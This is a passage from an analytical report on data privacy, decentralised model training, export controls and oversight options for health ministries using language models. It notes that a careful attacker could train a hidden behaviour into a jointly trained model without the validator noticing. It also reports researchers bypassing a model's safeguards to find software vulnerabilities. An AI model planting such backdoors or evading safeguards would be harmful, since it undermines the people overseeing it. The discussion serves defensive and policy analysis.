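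Separate modules make poisoning easier to deal with because the other owners can test each expert alone and leave it out if necessary. But others can also attack a module that they can inspect. Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how many documents it reproduced almost exactly within ten attempts. The public model did so for 0.1% of the documents, although it had not been trained on them, the mathematics expert alone for 1.6%, and the combined model for 0.7%. A publisher may tolerate that last rate, but for a hospital it would mean 70 of every 10,000 patient letters.

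Withdrawal also works only on copies whose holders agree to delete the expert, so a hospital that releases its expert publicly can't be sure that every copy will be deleted. Shi and colleagues advise anyone with private or sensitive data to train their expert with differential privacy first. Each owner can decide this separately, so a hospital could accept a weaker expert in return for the privacy guarantee without weakening a publisher's expert.

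## How large a model can be trained across the internet or across borders?

Owners who train separate modules, as in FlexOlmo, hardly need to communicate. Machines that train one model together must constantly exchange updates, which is slow over the internet. A group of independent owners has still trained a model of 72 billion weights over the internet, about the size of Switzerland's Apertus. Training it took about 1/140 of the computing estimated for GPT-5. A few national data centres on fast links could probably train much larger models, and they would run short of chips before bandwidth.

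### What a home connection allows

In ordinary training across several machines, each machine sends the others its changes to the weights after every batch of text, usually as one 32-bit number per weight. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second (Mbps) as a typical home upload speed, which is 36 billion bits in ten minutes. The machine has to both send its own changes and receive the combined ones, which leaves 18 billion bits for each. At 32 bits per weight, that is enough for a model of roughly 600 million weights.

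DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters. One exchange of data between machines would take about eight days at 60 Mbps, and training the model took about 235,000 exchanges, so training it at that speed would take about 5,000 years.

Data centres avoid the problem with very fast links. In NVIDIA's current systems, each chip can send data to other racks at 800 gigabits per second (Gbps), more than 13,000 times the speed of the home connection, and it can send data to chips in its own rack much faster than that. People training over the internet have to send less data instead, and each way of doing so makes the training slightly worse.

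### Fewer and smaller updates

DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each machine train alone for many steps before sharing its results. It resembles federated averaging but adds momentum from earlier rounds. Suppose two machines start a round with a weight at 1.0, and after 100 steps one has moved it to 1.4 and the other to 1.2. Federated averaging would set the shared value to the average, 1.3. With momentum, DiLoCo would move a weight that has been rising for some time a little past 1.3. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this produces much better models than plain averaging.

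The inventors found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. For DeepSeek v3 on home connections, that would cut the time from 5,000 years to about ten. Quality suffers because the sites' copies of the model drift apart, as they do when hospitals with different patients train a model together. A developer can limit the drift by giving every site a similar mix of text, which hospitals can't do with their patient data.

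SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo, also compresses the updates. It divides each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 14 bits, with 2 for a rough value and 12 for its position in the block. A block therefore shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146.

In a technique called error feedback, the machine stores the changes it left out and adds them to its next update. Suppose a machine has changes of 8, 3, 1 and 2 for four weights and can send only one of them. It sends the 8 and stores the rest. If the next round's changes are 1, 3, 1 and 0, the totals are 1, 6, 2 and 2, and the machine sends the 6. Small changes that keep pointing in the same direction add up until the machine sends them, though some arrive late. SparseLoCo shrinks the stored changes by 5% each round, so old corrections gradually fade.

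With 146-fold compression and 30 training steps between exchanges, someone with a 60 Mbps upload speed could upload each update for a model the size of DeepSeek v3 in about 41 minutes. Uploading all the updates would take about seven months, which is long but no longer implausible. However, no ordinary home computer could hold the model.

### Training while the data travel

The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 worked for 38 minutes at a time and then waited about seven for the exchange to finish. Streaming DiLoCo, a version of DiLoCo, sends the weights in pieces at staggered times while the chips continue training. Epoch AI estimates that this could have let the same network train a model about twice as large. Each correction arrives a few steps late, and the method works well only if that delay is short.

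Streaming DiLoCo still runs at the speed of the slowest site. Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google had a central program combine whichever updates had arrived without waiting for the rest. They tested this on eight groups of chips from two generations that ran at different speeds. When the program waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84% of the time, and the model averaged 54.4 on text tests and 37.6 on image tests. When it went ahead as soon as one group sent its update, the chips were never idle, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding a short grace period for late updates raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0, still with no idle time.

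Koneputugodage (2026) proposes training without keeping every machine's copy of the model identical. In the method described in Pluralis Research's *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, each machine averages its weights with a few others at a time, so a failed connection delays fewer machines. The copies never match exactly, and training becomes less stable the more they differ.

### Splitting the model between machines

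All these methods require each participant to hold a copy of the whole model, which rules out most home computers once models get large. Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet, divides the model instead. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis split a model of 8.6 billion weights into seven stages, each a group of consecutive layers. A volunteer's graphics card handles one stage, passes its results to a machine handling the next, and later receives corrections sent back from that next stage.

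This creates a different traffic problem, because the machines have to communicate for every small batch of text. In this model each token is a list of 5,120 numbers, so passing on a 4,096-token passage means sending 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds at 200 Mbps. Pluralis reduces the traffic about a hundredfold by building the model so that a much shorter list can describe each layer's output. This leaves the model with fewer weights to adjust, but it did no visible harm in the company's tests on models of about a billion weights. Long delays between machines and stages with too few volunteers still slow training.

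Dividing the model also means no volunteer has all the weights. Pluralis hopes this will let contributors own a model together and earn money from it. In this run, though, Pluralis kept its own machines at every stage and stored the saved copies, so it had the whole model.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* describes a method that gives each part of the model its own training target, so that machines don't have to wait for one another's results. The method nearly matched ordinary training on Wikipedia text, but with a very small model. In simulations, its quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of updates arrived on time.

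### Reinforcement learning with remote workers

Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 scattered machines generated attempts at problems, using about four times as much computing as the machines that updated the weights. The generating machines often use a model that is two to five updates old, so that work can continue while new weights are being sent out.

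Reinforcement learning can improve an existing model but doesn't replace the first stage of training. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a Chinese open-weight model. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

### What each extra participant costs

DiLoCo gets less efficient as more sites join, since each site trains on less of the text between exchanges. Epoch AI cites experiments in which eight sites needed about 1.5 times as much computing as one site for the same result. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the computing needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much as a single data centre, though this extrapolates far beyond eight sites.

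Results with eight sites also vary. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model of 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens and found almost no loss, with an average of 69.8 on text tests against 70.1 for ordinary training. They also found no loss with 9 billion weights. But they acknowledge that Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, got worse models from their version of DiLoCo than from ordinary training. Tuning may explain some of the difference. Google's researchers invented the method and have plenty of chips for adjusting its settings, while a volunteer project may get only one attempt.

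### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B came from the largest run so far in which strangers trained a model together over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues published the results in *Covenant-72B* in March 2026. The company Covenant AI organised the run with researchers at Mila, a Canadian AI institute. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, whereas Prime Intellect had chosen the participants in INTELLECT-1.

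In each round, every participant trained its own full copy of the model for 20 minutes, or 30 steps. It then uploaded a compressed update to online storage, downloaded the other selected participants' updates and combined them. This exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time training. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, almost all of them web text, with a final phase on higher-quality material such as code and mathematics. At the stated batch sizes and average number of participants, that works out to about 5,500 rounds, or 80 days.

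Some reports of the run say it had about 20 participants and others say more than 70, because the paper gives both a limit per round and a total for the whole run. The organisers used at most 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model. At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run. The true total may be higher because the paper counts registered identities, which can change hands.

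Each participant needed far more than a volunteer's gaming computer. The minimum was eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, the kind of server that Asad and Grunseid used to test enclaves. With an average of 16.9 participants, at least 135 such chips were at work on average. The participants' connections were probably fast too. Lidin and colleagues give the limits as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but those speeds don't fit their other figures. Each participant had to download up to 19 compressed updates of about 2 gigabytes each, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. At 500 megabytes per second it would take about 75 seconds, close to the 70 they measured. If the paper should say megabytes, the participants had connections of around 4 gigabits per second.

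The design would scale poorly to many more contributors because every participant downloads every chosen update. A round with 1,000 contributors would require each participant to download 2 terabytes. To avoid this, the organisers would have to combine updates in groups first or, as they did, accept only a few contributors per round.

### How Gauntlet scores strangers

An open training run attracts people who want the reward without doing the work. Covenant AI rewarded contributors through Bittensor, a blockchain network, and used a system called Gauntlet to decide who deserved a reward.

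In each round, a central validator samples the submitted updates, applies each one to the model, and scores the update by how much better the model then predicts a small amount of text. The validator keeps a running ranking of participants so that one lucky or unlucky round doesn't count for much. It also runs quick checks on every participant, for example that they are working from the current version of the model.

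A participant could pass that test by copying someone else's update, so Gauntlet assigns each participant particular pieces of text to train on. An update trained on those pieces should improve the model's predictions on them more than on other text. If an update helps more on random text than on the assigned pieces, the participant gets a negative score. The system also scales the chosen updates to a similar size before combining them, so that nobody can take over the model by sending an enormous one.

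These checks deal well with laziness and crude sabotage. They would work less well against a careful attacker who did the assigned work but also trained a hidden behaviour into the model, because the validator measures only how well the model predicts ordinary text. Gauntlet also can't be combined with the masks that hide hospitals' updates from their coordinator. The network depends on the validator's judgement and on Cloudflare's storage service, so it is less decentralised than its membership rules suggest.

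### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with models of similar size that other developers trained in single data centres, and with INTELLECT-1. Scores are percentages.

| | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 (65 billion weights) | INTELLECT-1 (10 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
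| Hard school science questions | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| Choosing the sensible end of a story | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |

The models learned from different text, so these scores can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but they make it hard to argue that the method ruins a model. Earlier attempts did much worse. Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model from another internet project, scored 24.2 on MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25.

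LLaMA-2, however, dates from July 2023, and a model that matches it is far behind by late 2026. After further training as a chat assistant, Covenant-72B solved 26.3% of the problems in MATH, a set of school competition questions that by 2025 were almost too easy to be a useful test of leading models. By the usual estimate, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a seventh of what DeepSeek v3 used and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. A health ministry choosing an open model in late 2026 would have much better options than Covenant-72B.

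### Volunteers at home

Pluralis's run, which ended in June 2026, is a better test of what people can do with their own computers. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, helped train the 8.6-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model learned almost as well as a copy trained in one place, and the network processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a data centre with H100 chips would.

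The volunteers needed connections of 200 Mbps, over three times the typical upload speed that Epoch AI assumes. They also depended on Pluralis, which ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines and kept four machines at each of the five stages in between, 44 in all. A central gatekeeper checked each newcomer's hardware and software, decided which stage it would serve and could later refuse to renew its access pass. "Permissionless" here means that Pluralis didn't choose contributors individually in advance, though it could turn any of them away.

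The run used about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP. The same network would need about 12 years to match the computing used to train DeepSeek v3. More volunteers would shorten that time, but recruiting enough of them is the main difficulty. Each volunteer holds only part of the model, so individual machines don't limit its size.

### Can these networks catch up?

Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest commercial runs had grown fivefold a year. The decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller. Epoch AI estimated that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued.

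Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen, because bandwidth isn't the main constraint. It thinks developers could combine the methods above to train much larger models than today's, though some combinations will fail. Finding enough computers is harder. The largest active network it found, which trained Covenant-72B, was about 300 times less powerful than a leading data centre.

The world as a whole has no shortage of chips. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, of which the largest single site held less than 2%, and many of the rest sit idle some of the time. It used two precedents to estimate how many a network could attract. It estimated that a 100-day run on the scale of Folding@home would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The machines that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data centre able to train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from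 these precedents that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that rapid growth could last another three to six years.

Those figures don't agree. At 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. By then the frontier would also have grown nearly a hundredfold, and the decentralised runs would still be about 20 times smaller than frontier runs. Epoch AI concludes that these networks won't catch up this decade, and its numbers support that conclusion more strongly than its article does.

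The runs published since then support the same conclusion. Continued 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, which was already under way when Epoch AI wrote, used about a twentieth of that, and the Pluralis run used even less. Two runs are too few to show that growth has stopped, since one well-funded project could change the trend. Such a project would need a source of funding, though, and Bitcoin attracted its $30 billion of machines by paying their owners.

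Epoch AI still expects decentralised networks to matter as a source of open models, though these would be some way behind the best commercial ones. Producing such models also seems the most realistic hope for the Foresight Institute's home clusters.

### A few national centres on fast links

Countries training a model together would be in a much better position than volunteers, because each could contribute a large data centre with professional staff and a dedicated connection. Companies already train across such sites. NVIDIA ran training for a 340-billion-weight model on about 3,000 GPUs split between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept over 96% of the speed it reached in a single data centre. The networking company DriveNets (2026) announced a link of 111.2 terabits per second between two sites 52 miles apart. At that speed, the exchange that would take eight days on a home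 connection would take under half a second. Both companies sell the equipment involved, but the physics behind these results is not disputed.

Distance still matters on such links, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, whatever the link's capacity, and congestion adds to the delay. Sites on different continents would therefore have to exchange updates less often, using methods like DiLoCo.

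Ordinary connections between data centres could also be enough. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard's (2026) summary of the Google work, reports that the team trained a model of 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 Gbps. This was more than 20 times faster than exchanging updates at every step over similar connections. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary training.

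A rough calculation suggests that a model of DeepSeek v3's size could be trained over such a link. To finish its 235,000 updates in 60 days, partners would have to complete each update in about 22 seconds, or a round of 100 in about 37 minutes. Exchanging all the changes from a round at 5 Gbps would take 2.4 hours, but cutting each number from 32 bits to 4 would reduce this to 18 minutes. The partners could send one round's changes in the background while they trained for the next. Nobody has published a test at that size. The largest models the Google team trained this way are more than 50 times smaller, and a method that loses no quality at 12 billion weights could still cause problems at 671 billion.

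Faults are a further reason to keep national sites loosely connected. In ordinary training, one broken chip can stop all the others. Google simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, and found that eight loosely connected groups did useful work 88% of the time. Douillard's summary compares this with 27% for ordinary training. The full paper also includes a better version of ordinary training, which carries on with the remaining chips after a failure and did useful work 58% of the time. The loosely connected system still did better, but by a smaller margin than in the summary. For a consortium, loose connections would also mean that a power cut in one country needn't stop the work in the others.

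The members would still have to decide how many sites to use. If Epoch AI's figures hold, spreading a $1.1 billion training run over eight countries could add as much as $550 million to the cost. Google's results suggest a much smaller increase. Until someone tests the method on a very large model, the members have good reason to build a few core facilities instead of one each, as Abecassis and colleagues advise.

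## Does protecting data make a country independent?

Few countries will train a leading model soon, even with partners, so most health ministries will keep using models that others built. A ministry may want privacy, meaning that nobody outside can read its files, continuity, meaning that nobody can take the model away, and control over how the model behaves and when that changes. Methods for hiding data provide privacy but not continuity, and some of them weaken continuity.

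| Method | Privacy | Continuity | Control over behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Yes, in a guarded building | No, the model's owner can withhold the decryption key | The ministry can detect a change of program but can't prevent it |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | No, the provider can stop answering | None, and the ministry can't tell which model answered |
| Secure multi-party computation | Yes, unless the parties collude | Worse than with one provider, if every party must take part | None, unless the ministry chose the model |
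| Federated learning | Partial, since updates can leak records | Yes, for members that keep the weights | Shared with the other members |
| Differential privacy | For individuals in the training data | No | No |
| Open weights | Depends on who runs the machine | Yes, for the version already downloaded | Yes, by retraining |

A foreign company can install its model in a ministry's own building and use an enclave to protect the weights. The enclave also lets the company cut off the ministry's access, because if the company stops sending the decryption key, the ministry loses the model at the next restart.

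Multi-party computation lets more people stop the work. If three computers must all take part, any of their three operators can end the calculation. If each computer is available 99% of the time, the calculation is available about 97% of the time.

### Orders for data held abroad

A provider may have to hand over files to a foreign government even when it stores them in the customer's own country. In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails that it kept in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant didn't reach that far, and the case was before the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. Under that law, a provider within American jurisdiction must produce data in its possession, custody or control, wherever the servers are. Moving a ministry's files from Virginia to Frankfurt doesn't change this obligation if the same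 company runs both data centres. In 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement, though he said this had never happened.

In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. It told organisations that still wanted to send data to add their own safeguards. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, described acceptable safeguards in its *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (2020) and said that contracts alone would usually not be enough. Mondaq's *EDPB Releases Recommendations for Supplementary Measures for Transfers of Personal Data* highlights the hardest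 case, in which a cloud provider needs the data unencrypted, as a company running a language model on ordinary servers does. The Board found no adequate safeguard for this case.

Under the Board's final text, EDPB (2021), an organisation can send the data without extra safeguards if it can show, and document, that it has no reason to believe the foreign law will apply to the data in practice. In 2023 the European Commission approved a new arrangement for certified American companies, which removes the need for extra safeguards while it remains in force. The Court had struck down both earlier arrangements.

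Keeping the encryption keys at home protects stored files, but not files that a model is processing. The CLOUD Act doesn't oblige a provider to decrypt data it has no keys for. Swiss data protection commissioners focused on the problem of data in use in a resolution in November 2025. According to Techzine's *Switzerland no longer wants American cloud in the public sector*, they accept encryption only if the provider never has the keys and the data stay encrypted throughout, a condition most modern cloud software can't meet. heise online's *Switzerland* reports that the resolution doesn't bind the federal administration, and that earlier objections to Microsoft's office software had hardly any effect.

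Homomorphic encryption would satisfy the Swiss condition, but for now it requires too much computation for large models. The European Board's annex also accepts processing split between independent providers in different countries, provided that their governments aren't cooperating to collect all the pieces. Enclaves are harder to classify because the processor does decrypt the data, though only inside the enclave. In *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), Germany's data protection authorities (DSK) complain that sellers use the term "confidential computing" for anything from encrypted memory to simple access restrictions. They also reject the advertising claim that it keeps data secret even from the cloud operator as too general. The CLOUD Act doesn't mention enclaves, so a ministry using them would be relying on an untested argument that data inside an enclave are outside the provider's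 control.

### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

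The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day.

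Foresight describes this as researchers losing access to Mythos. Since Mythos 5 had only a few users, most outside researchers will have lost Fable 5 instead. This was milder than a full cut-off, because Anthropic's other models stayed online and customers could switch to a slightly older one. But a ministry that had built a service around the new model would have had no warning, and encrypting its files would not have kept the service running.

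The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China, but that one covering all foreigners worldwide was unprecedented. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), published on Mondaq, notes that department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

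Fable 5 also behaved differently when it came back. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The filter passes blocked requests to an older model and tells the user. A hospital's software team that relied on Fable 5 would have had to accept this change. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, so using the strongest public model also meant giving up some privacy.

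A government can also miss out on a model without any order blocking access. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, reportedly didn't get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release (*Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, The Next Web, September). The EU's cyber security agency reportedly had access only to the older version.

In a white paper from August, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend running frontier AI locally and negotiating guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts (summarised in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK*, 2026). They are right about contracts, because a company can't promise to disobey its own government. Running the AI locally helps only if the ministry holds usable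 weights, because someone abroad still controls the key to sealed ones.

### China's draft and the published weights

The obvious protection against another such letter is for a ministry to download model weights in advance, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), exporting a large model's weights, source code or architecture would require a licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities.

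The draft exempts technology that is already public, through open release or a published paper. It wouldn't affect a ministry's use of DeepSeek v3, but it could restrict access to the model's successor. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by late October, but four had passed 2 trillion weights. The top-ten test could also cover smaller models, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and counts popularity as well as ability.

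The Chinese government proposes an automatic licence for new open releases above the thresholds. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, thinks officials mainly want to monitor releases, since open models are central to China's AI strategy. But the new system would also let officials delay or block a release. Automatic licences have so far covered only goods, for which they usually take ten working days. On 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, still described the rules as a proposal, though exporters must already register.

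The draft's rules for foreign users would poorly suit a ministry seeking independence. Using a restricted model through an app or over the internet would not require a licence, nor would running a lightweight version on a local device. Running the full model on servers abroad would require one, unless its weights were already public. The licence-free options would therefore mostly leave the strongest version under Chinese control.

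Washington could also close off this fallback. The Surrey white paper notes that the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models. If it asked allies to do the same, the US government would control both each country's main supply and its reserve.

### How far behind the open models are

The best open-weight models are roughly half a year behind the best closed ones, according to the latest measurements. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports two measurements by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, about equal to Claude Opus 4.6, an American model some six months older. In June an official at Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at five to seven months,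 according to Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. These estimates are much closer together than earlier ones, which ranged from three to 15 months.

They are also from the summer, and developers on both sides have released new models since. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5. But that ranking is weak evidence of how well a model handles medical letters in Irish or Arabic. A ministry would learn more by testing both kinds of model on a few hundred of its own records.

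For summarising those records, a model as good as an American one from early 2026 is probably enough. Being half a year behind matters more to the people defending the hospital's network, since attackers use the newest models. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that known attacks have mostly exploited unpatched systems and default passwords, so a mid-sized country gets more protection from fixing those than from training its own advanced model.

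For a foreign ministry, the relevant gap is also smaller than the gap to the best existing model, because the ministry's alternative is the best closed model it is allowed to buy. If Washington reserves Mythos 5 for American organisations, the ministry can't use it.

### Chips and signing keys

Three American companies, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, make most of the chips with enclaves. When the ministry checks an attestation, the chain of certificates ends at a key that the chip maker holds. If a government secretly ordered the maker to certify a fake chip, the ministry's check would pass, just as checks passed with the keys that researchers stole in the TEE.fail attack. No such order is publicly known, but the ministry has no technical way to rule one out.

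An enclave also needs continuing support from its chip maker. The checker relies on lists from Intel or NVIDIA showing which chips and software versions are still trustworthy, and those lists expire. If the company stopped issuing new ones, the ministry would eventually have to reject its own machines or rely on outdated lists. A country that adopts enclaves to reduce its reliance on a foreign cloud company therefore becomes more dependent on a foreign chip company.

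Ordinary use of a GPU doesn't have this weakness. A chip already in the rack keeps working if its maker stops supplying the country, though security fixes and spare parts would stop coming. The harder problem comes when the machines wear out or the ministry needs more.

New American rules, in force since 19 November 2026, show how quickly the supply of chips can tighten. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), most exports of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence. Even if Malaysia's government keeps all its encryption keys in Kuala Lumpur, the country will still need American permission for its next large cluster.

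The rules also apply to chips that buyers already have. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that they bind data-centre operators outside the United States. Exporters need a licence for any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100 chips provide, counting linked sites together. A ministry renting from a domestic cloud company should therefore ask who the other customers are, because the company could lose its supply of chips if it has a large Chinese customer.

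In February 2026, Switzerland's public health office asked for health-data infrastructure with no component technically or legally dependent on a foreign jurisdiction, according to Mondaq's *Cloud Usage and Digital Sovereignty*. Read literally, this requirement excludes almost any server able to run a large language model. A more useful tender would specify which dependencies are tolerable and how long the service must keep running if a supplier withdraws.

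### Three routes for one ministry

The ministry that wants to summarise patient records could rent a foreign closed model running inside an enclave, run an open-weight model on a domestic cloud, or run the same open model on machines it owns.

| | Foreign closed model in an enclave | Open-weight model on a domestic cloud | Open-weight model on owned machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Good against the operator's staff, but relies on the chip maker and a guarded building | The operator may be able to read files, but answers to domestic courts | Best, if the ministry's own security is good |
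| Continuity | The model's owner or its government can end access | The ministry keeps the weights and can change provider | Lasts as long as the hardware and spare parts |
| Control over behaviour | The provider decides | The ministry decides, within what the model can do | The same |
| Cost | Low for light use | Rises with hours rented | Mostly paid in advance, whether or not the machines are busy |
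| Gap to the best closed models | None, if the owner offers its best model this way | About six months | About six months, or more if the machines can't hold the largest models |

Whether owning servers is cheaper than renting them depends mainly on how busy they are. Suppose a server with eight B200 chips costs $500,000 and lasts five years, with $18,000 a year for electricity and $80,000 for staff and space. Owning it costs about $198,000 a year. If a domestic cloud charges $4 an hour per chip, renting the same server costs $32 an hour, so owning is cheaper above about 6,200 hours of use a year, or 17 hours a day. Hospitals write most of their letters in the daytime, so a ministry would struggle to use the server for that long unless it saved up old files to process at night. It would also need a second server to keep working through a breakdown, and that would nearly double the bill.

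Memory also limits the choice of model, making the open models closest to the frontier the hardest to run on the ministry's own servers. A server with eight B200s holds about 1.5 terabytes, just enough for DeepSeek v3 at two bytes per weight. At the same precision, a model with more than 2 trillion weights takes over 4 terabytes and needs at least three such servers, unless the ministry compresses it.

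For patient records, the domestic cloud looks like the best default. The ministry loses about half a year of model capability and some privacy to a provider it can sue, but nobody abroad can switch off the model. The ministry should keep its own copy of the weights and of the data it used to adapt them, so that it can change providers. The provider must be a domestic company as well as having its data centre in the country, because a local subsidiary of an American firm is still subject to the CLOUD Act. Ministry-owned machines make sense for the most sensitive files and for work that must continue in a crisis, and a small cluster could cover those.

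A foreign enclave is still the right choice for difficult tasks where an interruption would be tolerable, if the model's owner agrees to offer the model that way. A ministry that uses one should move a day's work to its open model every few months to find out what breaks before anyone cuts off its access to the enclave.

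## Can private and decentralised computing be overseen?

A sealed machine, or enclave, that hides a ministry's patient files from the cloud company also hides a customer who is using a model to plan break-ins. When many owners train a model together, officials have no single company to question. Both make oversight harder, but enclaves and cryptographic proofs can also let outsiders test a model, or check which one is running, without seeing anyone's secrets. The most promising measures for overseeing dispersed training are older ones, such as registers, informants and inspections.

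### What an operator can still watch for

A company that hosts a model can normally scan requests for signs of misuse and read the suspicious ones. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can do this. If requests arrived encrypted and a host could not decrypt them, it could neither scan nor read them.

A cloud company would still have its billing records, and Ansari notes that cloud companies also log power draw and network traffic. In tests, software using only such signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Cloud companies could also verify who their large customers are, as banks do. They could count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold, without reading any data.

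These measures suit rules about large training runs but do little about misuse of a finished model, because a request for help with breaking into a hospital network uses the chips in much the same way as a request to summarise a letter. Catching misuse requires a program that reads the text. That program could run inside an enclave, and the customer could check beforehand, through attestation, what it reports and to whom. In multi-party computation, the servers could compute the program's verdict together and reveal only that. This is harder with homomorphic encryption, because the verdict is encrypted under the customer's own key.

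False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a provider handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its filter catches 99 of those but also flags one harmless request in 1,000. It would flag about 1,100 requests a day, only 9% of them dangerous. Investigators would need to read the flagged requests, not just count them, to tell which were dangerous. The provider can refuse every flagged request, which would block about 1,000 harmless ones a day, or it can let the enclave release them to a reviewer. A health ministry would dislike either choice, since ordinary medical notes mention overdoses and poisons and could trigger the filter.

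A provider could also choose to see only totals. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes how Google learns about overall use of its keyboard and voice recorder apps without seeing any one person's content. An AI provider that counted flagged requests this way would learn that attempts to write malware had doubled in a week, but not which accounts to close.

Customers also need independent experts to examine the sealed software. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint that users check, so a malicious insider at Meta could have made it run extra code unnoticed.

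### Safety tests inside a sealed machine

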